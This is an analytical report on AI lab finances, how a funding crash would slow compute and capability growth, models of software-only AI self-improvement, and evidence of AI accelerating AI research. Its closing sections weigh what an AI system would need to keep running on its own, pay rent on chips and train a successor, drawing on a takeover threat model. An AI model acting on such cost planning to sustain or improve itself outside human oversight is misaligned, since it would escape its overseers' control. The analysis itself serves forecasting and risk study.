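One company can belong to all three groups. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both also rent computing power to Anthropic and resell its Claude models. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Lenders also helped fund a deal called Big Sky, in which a company created for the deal raised $35 billion to buy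 chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom backed most of the debt. If one of these groups lost confidence, the others could quickly follow.

### Revenue, spending and cash

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports its latest results, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) adds its spending on compute. OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* relies on documents that OpenAI gave investors, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relies on unnamed people who know the company's finances. Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond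 what it takes in.

The table shows these figures alongside the industry's capital spending, which pays for chips, buildings and other long-lasting assets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the estimates of capital spending and OpenAI's compute.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Investor documents seen by journalists |
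| OpenAI's operating loss, same quarter, excluding some costs | $10.9 billion | Investor documents seen by journalists |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed people |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony by its president |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | Company filing |
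| Anthropic's spending on compute, same quarter | $10 billion | Company filing |
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion a year | Outside estimate |

The cloud companies lead this capital spending, and revenue from customers could not easily replace their investment. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year, about a ninth of what the industry spends on construction and equipment. The comparison is a little unfair because much of the equipment serves other companies, and the two used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

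If investors abandoned AI start-ups, the cloud companies could keep building for a while. But spending on AI already takes most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI, so they would struggle to increase it without borrowing or selling shares. In October, doubts about debt-funded data centres led to a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta, one of the richest companies, was still trying to raise up to $95 billion for AI by selling shares.

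### Whether revenue could pay for compute

Anthropic could pay for its present compute from revenue, though only just. Its $567 million operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

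Anthropic could also cut a lot of its spending. In the first half of the year, it used $2.4 billion of its $8.95 billion compute budget to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and its own use of Claude. The company could therefore shrink its research and stay in business, although customers might leave if its models fell behind.

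The next increase in compute would be harder to pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, while Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Another quarter of growth at the latest rate, 47%, would bring revenue to about $100 billion, but Anthropic has other costs to cover, and a crash would probably slow its sales. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

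Money from past investors gives Anthropic some protection. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and raised more than $100 billion in its November share sale. These sums would cover the five deals for more than two years even if it had no revenue. But its contracts make a long slump dangerous. It must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Dario Amodei has said that misjudging growth by a year, or growing 5x a year when the company had planned for 10x, would bankrupt it.

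OpenAI could not pay for its current compute from revenue. Its third-quarter revenue covered just under half of its costs, even by the more favourable measure in the table. Including pay in shares, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI could afford at most about half of its 2025 research spending if it had to rely on revenue of $10 billion a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it kept 39% of its revenue after paying to run its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. At that rate, $10 billion of revenue would leave $3.9 billion. Sales and marketing cost an average of $1.4 billion a quarter in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost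 $21 billion doing it*. Subtracting that leaves at most $2.5 billion for research, compared with the $4.8 billion a quarter that OpenAI spent on it in 2025.

OpenAI's savings would delay these cuts by about a year. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first quarter, and had raised $11 billion of a planned $20 billion round by early November, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. If it burns $45 billion in 2026, as expected, it will enter 2027 with about $43 billion and burn $40 billion of that during the year. This estimate leaves out money that earlier investors have promised but not yet paid. OpenAI's forecasts are also unreliable. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, but a year later it expected to burn $25 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

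Even rapid growth in sales would not pay for the compute OpenAI wants. In a July presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the company forecast $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on compute and $262 billion of other costs. To operate on revenue alone, it would have to cut the compute budget by about a third. That would probably reduce its revenue, since it needs compute to serve customers and to build the models they pay for.

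### How capability responds to compute growth

Losing outside money would slow the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much that would slow the growth of AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. At a 50% success rate, time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and the paper's model connects the two trends.

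The model starts from effective compute. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, so the speed of improvement depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k · E^λ ÷ A^β. More experimental compute raises this rate, while each past improvement lowers it because the easiest ideas have already been found. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the two effects balance within months, and efficiency then grows at λ/β times that rate.

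Now suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. Training compute and efficiency then both grow in proportion to that total. Because compute and time horizons have each grown at a steady rate, Whitfill and colleagues infer that every 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, s. This gives their main result:

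growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth. Values from the paper give an s of about 0.45 and a λ/β of about 0.95. With these, if compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows 3.7-fold and the time horizon doubles about every seven months. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

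One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 plans for compute spending, under which spending stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On those plans, AI agents would be able to complete half of month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on such tasks would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed would come after compute growth slows. Investors are still paying in this forecast, so a funding crash would cause longer delays.

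The model also implies that, for AI systems built with the same methods, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ mainly in size. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% once they corrected for how much data each model was trained on.

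This supports the model, but the evidence comes from only two model families, and the line flattened for the largest models. If that flattening is real, extra compute helps less as models grow. Accounting for it lengthened the forecast delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

The model's most questionable assumption is that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, adding researchers, human or AI, would make no difference, so the model rules out software-only self-improvement. In an appendix version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes that hiring continues as before. In a funding crash, companies would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the slowdown back towards 50%.

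### If compute stopped growing

Taken literally, the main result says that time horizons would stop growing as soon as compute did. But it describes the balance that research reaches while compute grows steadily. The equation for dA/dt also covers a fixed amount of experimental compute, and its solution is then

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the efficiency when compute stops growing, g is its growth rate at that moment and t is the number of years since. Efficiency continues to rise, but as a power of time and no longer exponentially. Its growth rate falls to g ÷ (1 + β·g·t). With β equal to 1, for example, efficiency increases by the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total.

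Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.27. Their estimates give the ratio λ/β but not β itself, so the table uses two values of β. If β is ½, research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, as in Gan's model.

| Years at constant compute | Efficiency, β = 1 | Efficiency, β = ½ | Time horizon, β = 1 | Time horizon, β = ½ |
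|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3× | 2.7× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 5 | 7.3× | 17× | 2.5× | 3.7× |
| 10 | 14× | 54× | 3.3× | 6.1× |

At the old pace, time horizons would grow 3.3-fold in a year and sixfold in 18 months. Ten years of constant compute would therefore produce roughly as much progress as 12 to 18 months did before.

The first year's efficiency gain falls within the 1.5- to 3-fold annual range suggested in the previous section for research after a stop. By the tenth year, however, efficiency would be growing by only 10 to 20% a year. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as they do in this model, the earlier range is too high for a long stop.

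Developers could also get a one-off gain by moving chips from experiments to training. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses about a tenth of research compute. A developer that put all its research compute into training would have ten times as much training compute, enough to make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, but it would have to stop its experiments in the meantime.

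### Why a funding stop would take effect slowly

Compute would keep growing for a while after the money stopped, because companies order it long before they use it. Anthropic's capacity in mid-2026, for instance, came partly from purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of expansion takes, from planning to use.

| Main constraint | Size of a developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
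|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

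If funding for new projects stopped at the end of 2026, chip deliveries might fall by the middle of 2027. The shortfall in new data centres would come mostly in 2028 and 2029, and the shortfall in new chip factories around 2031. This assumes that builders finish the projects they have started. If lenders refused to pay the next instalment on half-built sites, compute growth would slow much sooner.

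The same delays would slow a recovery. If investors returned after two years, developers could rent idle chips at once but would wait another two or three years for new large data centres. Builders can sometimes work faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to lead times. In 2025 it estimated that, even without a crash, these longer lead times could delay when one company has a trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030 to 2035.

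### A slowdown or the end of the present pace

The existing chips would still be there after a crash, which is the best reason to expect progress to continue. Other companies would rent a bankrupt company's chips, probably at lower rents. Even without a bankruptcy, xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which was growing faster. Since OpenAI and Anthropic used less than about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the strongest developers could expand for several years by taking over other companies' chips, if they could pay the rent.

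The total stock of computing power would also keep growing if spending stopped rising. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. If annual spending stayed flat after a year of tripling, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. If spending fell by three-quarters instead, the stock would still grow by a fifth to a quarter each year, as long as few old chips failed.

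On these figures, a crash would also end the present pace of progress. Under the law that Whitfill and colleagues propose, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to about two years by the third year. If spending fell by three-quarters, doubling would take more than three years. Cheaper chips would soften the effect for the surviving developers, but the total stock of chips would have nearly stopped growing. OpenAI would probably have to halve its research at the same time. A government could replace some of the missing money, but restoring the old pace would take hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

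Even without a crash, investors would have to put in much more money to sustain that pace. Once the leading developers have most of the world's AI compute, their share can't rise much further, so their compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep growing fourfold each year, capital spending would then have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A crash would therefore probably bring forward a slowdown that was already likely within a few years.

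## Whether AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out the possibility of AI systems doing the work of human researchers. If they did, each better method would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could find the next method sooner. This is called software-only self-improvement, and it is the main reason to think that AI might keep improving quickly after the supply of chips or money stopped.

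AI self-improvement can involve a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, rather than one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a system, in which each round of improvements helps with the next.

AI self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips could speed up, hold steady or slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress speeds up with no added chips or human researchers. In an "intelligence explosion", a more extreme case, capabilities would in theory become infinite in a finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think it might not happen, because ideas could get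 harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

The previous section's equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, can show when progress would speed up. If R stands for all the effort that goes into research, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

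Suppose that AI systems do all the research. A developer has 100,000 chips for running them and each AI researcher needs ten chips, so it has 10,000 researchers. If a better algorithm halves the computing that each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The table uses a β of 1 and assumes that efficiency first doubles in six months.

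| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87× | 1× | 1.23× |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. By the relationship in the previous section, that would lengthen the time horizon about 23-fold. At the old pace, with chip supplies still growing, the same gain would take about 32 months, slightly less than the 35 months in the first column. So even an accelerating process could take about three years to catch up with progress at the old pace, because it would start without help from new chips. Most of the speed-up would come in the following year, when the process would in theory go through infinitely many more doublings, though in practice it would hit some limit first.

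A λ of 1.2 could arise because better algorithms can make AI researchers smarter as well as reduce the compute they need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ itself is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's efforts. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a separate number for how much research each chip can do as technology improves. If a 1% improvement in technology raised research input by 1.5%, and λ were 0.8, their product would be 1.2, as in the first column of the table.

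Estimates of λ/β from past progress are close to 1, the dividing line between slowdown and acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues' figures give about 0.95 for experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio for all research effort exactly 1. With estimates this close to 1, a small error could change the forecast from a slowdown to an acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns to research and argue that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns without more chips.

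### Whether thought can replace experiments

In the calculation above, research effort grows whenever the number of AI researchers does. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiments are essential, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu split research effort into labour and research compute. In their formula, σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows the formula's results if labour grows and research compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

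| AI research labour | Research effort, σ = 2 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | Nearly 2× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2× |

When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort above a fixed ceiling. Algorithms would still improve, but progress would slow as described in the previous section for constant compute. For example, if β was 1 and AI labour permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would rise about 26-fold in ten years rather than 14-fold.

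The conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore depend on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute are equally important, λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without help from AI.

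They tried to estimate σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee. These companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

A second version of the calculation gave almost the opposite answer. It counted how many experiments each company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff pay because the models grew quickly. The companies still spent a growing share of their research money on them, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. In this version σ was about zero, so more AI labour without more experiments would add nothing.

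The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 annual observations and did not know how much compute the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which would make experimental compute nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not change either estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it quite likely changed over the years, and that would affect the estimates.

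Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of computing power but think AI researchers could find ways around the problem. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, making algorithms twice as efficient also makes a developer's largest model more capable, and testing an idea at that level still takes the same fraction of its chips. AI would get around the limit more easily if it became steadily better at predicting large results from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size was just as informative, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. But Sanderson and colleagues' experiments showed that some methods look bad in small models and only help in larger ones, so making these predictions well would be hard to learn.

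Training a new model also often takes months. Efficiency could not keep doubling every 1.7 months if each doubling required a new three-month training run. Eth and Davidson again see possible workarounds, such as shortening runs as algorithms improve. But shorter runs use up some of the efficiency gains that developers could have used to train a better model.

The size of the final training run might also limit what better algorithms could achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from methods that help most in large runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, each improvement raises capability only while there is enough training compute to use it, so with chips fixed, capability would eventually stop rising even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because developers kept building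 larger clusters. If the clusters stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems do not yet do all of the research, so the feedback is weaker than in the first calculation. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, measure its strength by multiplying three quantities. Progress would speed up by itself if

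return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The paper sets the return to research, λ/β, at 1. It estimates the effect of efficiency on capability from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity is the effect of capability on research effort. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, for instance, so switching to the newer model would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

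Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure using a survey of Anthropic engineers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and the surveyed engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out at a gain of 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably overestimating the benefit.

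With these figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, but research effort would have to double for progress to keep the same pace. If β is 1 and both chips and staff stay fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, compared with twice as long without any help from AI. So at its estimated strength, the feedback would make a slowdown much milder but would not prevent it.

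This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use the older estimate of a threefold gain each year, which gives a threshold of 15% a point. With Ho's overall guess of tenfold, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. With the 1.5-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found in small experiments, it rises to 42%. A faster increase in research effort would also raise the threshold, and effort has probably been growing faster since companies began using coding agents. The 9% estimate is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration, especially as it averages over a period in which AI became much more useful.

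Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures above imply that it would need to be a little under twice as strong. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They find that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

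Even if the feedback became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. Suppose two parts of a model's algorithms each account for half of its computation, and AI researchers can improve only one. Reducing that part's computation to almost nothing would make the whole model only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until somebody improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, taking the fruit that is easiest to reach. An impressive series of early discoveries would then be weak evidence of how quickly later ones would come.

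A comparison with mathematics is more optimistic. AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. According to Noahpinion, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same thing to happen there. Both fields have many problems that reward persistence. But mathematicians can check a proof without running anything, while testing an idea for training a large model may take thousands of chips.

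### What AI has done in AI research so far

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose models it describes. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. According to Naam, the company's chart shows Claude leading or collaborating on more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously.

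Companies have also tested models on narrower research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, such as making code run faster. These problems suit AI because it can try many changes and measure each result. Models did much worse at complicated debugging. Anthropic also compared models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the previous year's models.

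Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objects that evidence like this shows faster coding under human control, and that better AI will also require new ideas. The 64% partly answers him, because judging what to try next is closer to having ideas than coding is, but those researchers had still chosen the project.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. OpenAI's own data, which Naam discusses, suggest that the system needs a good deal of help. Without human intervention, the company's models completed 86% of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would have taken a person only about 15 minutes.

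That is far below the three hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks at the same success rate. The tasks are different, so both measurements could be right. A long research project has many steps, and if each has an 80% chance of success, ten steps will all succeed only 11% of the time. An AI system could do better by noticing and correcting its own mistakes, or much worse if an early mistake ruined everything that followed.

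In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, outside researchers Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can handle a whole research question. They gave agents questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. One test was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was much the same. The test is useful because the agents could not have copied a published answer, but two papers are a very small sample, and the companies that make these models have since released stronger ones.

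### Whether Anthropic has already sped up

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

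METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important. Part of the change is visible only in unreleased models, which may explain why Naam, who wrote earlier and used public data, saw no acceleration.

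The result is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR itself warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that easy-to-check tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

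The employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, a doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model scored less than about five index points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

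Anthropic kept adding chips throughout this period, so METR's assessment doesn't directly show what would happen on a fixed stock. A rough estimate can start from Forethought's simulation of self-improvement, which assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its pace before the speed-up, and compute still contributes 0.5 of that, software contributes the other 1.4. With its chips frozen, the company would then progress at about 1.4 times its old pace, at least at first. Lorica's lower figure of 1.4 for the overall speed would give about 0.9 times the old pace.

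On these estimates, AI may already be offsetting roughly all of the immediate loss from a freeze on chips. But the loss would grow over time, because the recent software progress also relied on a growing supply of compute for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it says it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

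Progress on benchmarks might also speed up while other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The narrow capabilities would still be enough to drive further algorithmic progress, since only they feed back into research.

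### What a fixed stock of chips still requires

An AI system that did all its own research would still depend on the people who kept its chips running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes between an AI improving itself autonomously and no longer needing human infrastructure.

Electricity would be a fairly small part of the cost. A data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, would need about 140 megawatts at the average rate given in the first section. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $100 million a year, less than 2% of Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion.

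Repairs would be harder if nobody was making new chips. If 10% of the chips failed each year, operators would have to find about 8,000 replacements in the first year to keep the stock the same size. They could take chips from other data centres for a while. Without replacements, better algorithms could still make up for the losses for a long time. Even in the slowest case in the first table, efficiency would still be growing by about 30% a year after a decade, although fewer working chips would mean fewer AI researchers and slower progress. People would have to swap broken parts and maintain the cooling and power equipment, unless robots could do it.

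On a fixed stock of chips, AI systems doing research would also compete with experiments and customers for computing power. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, that is about $150,000 per researcher annually. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

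The owner would therefore give up much more than the price of electricity. If the 81,000 H100-equivalents could rent for $2 an hour each, they would bring in about $1.4 billion a year, 14 times the power bill. The owner would have to forgo that income, or someone else would have to pay it as rent, for as long as the AI kept improving itself.

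## Whether an AI system could earn the money for its own computing

An AI system could in principle pay the rent on its computing by running a business or selling its work. Without an investor, it would need some income to keep running, more to fine-tune itself and far more to train a stronger successor. It might therefore cover its running costs but never come close to earning enough to train a successor.

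### What each step would cost

The price of renting an H100 depends on the provider and the terms. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from companies that specialise in AI chips stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $5.97 for chips that customers reserve in blocks and pay for in advance, according to an October update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

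To keep running on rented chips, an AI needs enough memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte of weights in the largest open models needs 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold the weights and leave some memory for computation. At $2.74 an hour each, the 16 chips cost $44 an hour, or $384,000 a year. A much smaller model that fits on one chip would cost $24,000 a year.

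Light fine-tuning is cheap by comparison. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time, a billion tokens of examples therefore take

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the job takes about 210 chip-hours and costs less than $600. Reinforcement learning can cost thousands of times more, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. The table uses 10^24 FLOP as an example of a heavy run.

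| Step | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a one-chip model for a year | 8,760 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $52,000 |
| Run a terabyte-sized model for a year | 140,000 | $384,000 | $495,000 | $837,000 |
| Light fine-tuning (3 × 10^20 FLOP) | 210 | $570 | $740 | $1,200 |
| Heavy post-training (10^24 FLOP) | 690,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Train a new model (10^26 FLOP) | 69 million | $190 million | $245 million | $415 million |

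The last row covers only one successful run. If experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies, the total would be about $1.9 billion at the lowest price. A run of 10^26 FLOP might also be too small to beat the best current models. Renting 100,000 H100s for a hundred days would cost about $660 million, and GPT-6 Astra took more chips than that.

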